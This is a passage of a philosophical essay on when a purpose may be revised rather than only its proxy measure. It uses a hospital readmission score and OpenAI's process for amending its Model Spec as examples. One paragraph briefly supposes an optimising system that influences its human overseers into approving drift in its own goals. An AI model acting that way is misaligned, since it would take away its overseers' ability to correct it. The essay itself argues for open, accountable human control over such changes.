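One participant said of a criterion that "it's hard to know until you see it". Several philosophers think this is true of our ends in general, and that it is therefore a mistake to fix a purpose rigidly.

Several philosophers have disputed Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about means and not about ends. He wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai's paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*, from the early 1960s, takes the opposite view. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that people typically start with a vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying career, and that the hard part is working out what would count as having it. Similarly, a doctor may never ask whether to heal, but does have to ask what healing would mean for a 90-year-old man with three chronic illnesses. Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final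 Ends* (1994) extends this to things we want for their own sake, which we can also reason about by specifying them and seeing how well they fit with our other commitments.

John Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) borrows Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners like the taste of the meat, and from then on people burn down a house whenever they want pork. The story is absurd only because we judge an end together with what it takes to reach it. Dewey treats an end as a kind of hypothesis, and we learn whether it was worth adopting by seeing what happens when we pursue it.

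Much of this is compatible with the loop. Wiggins's doctor makes a purpose more specific without changing how the old cases are judged. Dewey's point is harder to reconcile with it. Suppose the hospital learns that aggressive treatment keeps many dying patients alive for a few more weeks in intensive care, and that their families mostly regret it. The hospital may decide that it owes these patients comfort instead. Cases it had clearly counted as successes now count as failures, so it has replaced part of its purpose, and it was probably right to do so.

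The best reply is to fix who may revise the purpose and how, while letting its content change. The hospital's board, including patients' representatives, might have this authority, but managers whose bonuses depend on the score would not, nor would any software that optimises it. The board should amend the purpose separately from judging results, or it will be tempted to rescue a failing programme by redefining success. It should also keep the old statement of purpose and report results under both versions for a while, so that the new one doesn't hide any failure to make intensive care patients healthier.

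I would not call this a complete answer, one might object on Dewey's behalf, because the board's own judgement can drift. 

Board members who read the readmission figures every month face the same pressure as the managers, and an optimiser that can influence its overseers could influence them too. The board would then approve the drift even though its procedure stayed fixed. Even a properly appointed board could decide wrongly, for example by voting to prefer profitable patients. The procedure does ensure that the change is made openly and that somebody is accountable for it.

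### How OpenAI amends its Model Spec

OpenAI follows roughly this arrangement with its Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, where they need to understand what people intend and value.

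OpenAI keeps the authority to amend its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. It also compares the Spec to a constitution and argues that published rules constrain change, because any change has to be explicit.

Publication lets outsiders check whether the purpose has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version of the Model Spec with the previous one and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. The red-line principles were the same, and the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, was essentially the same. Much of the new material makes existing aims more specific. For example, several pages cover how a model should use what it knows from earlier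 conversations.

Two changes are harder to classify as revisions to the proxy or to the purpose. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to a level they can. Mowshowitz disliked this but relayed an AI model's opinion that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. If that opinion is right, the move changes no old verdict. OpenAI also removed sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and said it was retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. One way to settle the argument would be to find responses that clearly violated the old sections and check whether the new Spec still rules them out.

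When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be justified, since the unplanned behaviour is sometimes better, but this is also how a purpose gets changed to fit its proxy. The main protection is that people have to make the change openly and defend it. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of its current models, which ties the document closely to what training can already achieve.

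Amending the purpose also makes progress harder to measure. OpenAI publishes scores for how well successive models comply with the Spec, and acknowledges that the scores slightly favour newer models because it judged the older ones against later policies. The hospital would have the same problem if it graded last year's patients by this year's statement.

In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, though the public has no vote.

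Under the new text, the models themselves may similarly propose but not decide. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI, including those in the Spec. A model that expects a future amendment should therefore raise the issue and keep following the current version. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully live up to the document, so this describes how it intends them to behave.

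### Is the purpose only a higher proxy?

A sceptic could say that none of this protects a purpose, because there is no purpose to protect, only proxies. Readmissions are a proxy for health, but "able to manage at home after a year" is also a proxy, presumably for a good life, and any description of a good life will leave something out. Fixing the purpose would then only mean choosing which proxy to stop questioning, and $\Phi$ in the notation for the two loops would be just another $\Psi$.

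The sceptic is right that every statement of a purpose is incomplete and that every outside check is a measurement. The loop can still work without an ultimate purpose, as long as there is an independent standard that can show when the score is wrong. For example, the hospital can discover that its readmission rate no longer tracks survival without first working out what makes a life good.

People often use particular cases to judge a general statement, whereas the regress also assumes that each statement gets its authority from a more general one above it. People can see that sending a man home to die on day 10 was a failure without a theory of health, and that verdict counts against the score regardless of the mission statement. The families' regrets about intensive care counted against the mission statement too. Such verdicts can be wrong, and the grading study found that they shift, so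 they are evidence about the purpose, not a final definition of it.

An outside check can show whether the score and the standard disagree about particular patients. Several checks give stronger evidence if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a patient survey and a case review would each wrongly reject a sound score 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will reject it only 1% of the time, but if both rely on the same discharge notes, that figure could be close to 10%.

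No check can settle whether the standard is worth having. The board can't learn from better survival data whether three months in hospital are worth more than one month at home, and patients will disagree about it. A check also can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. If patients go home earlier because their daughters give up work to nurse them, a survey of patients may show only improvement.
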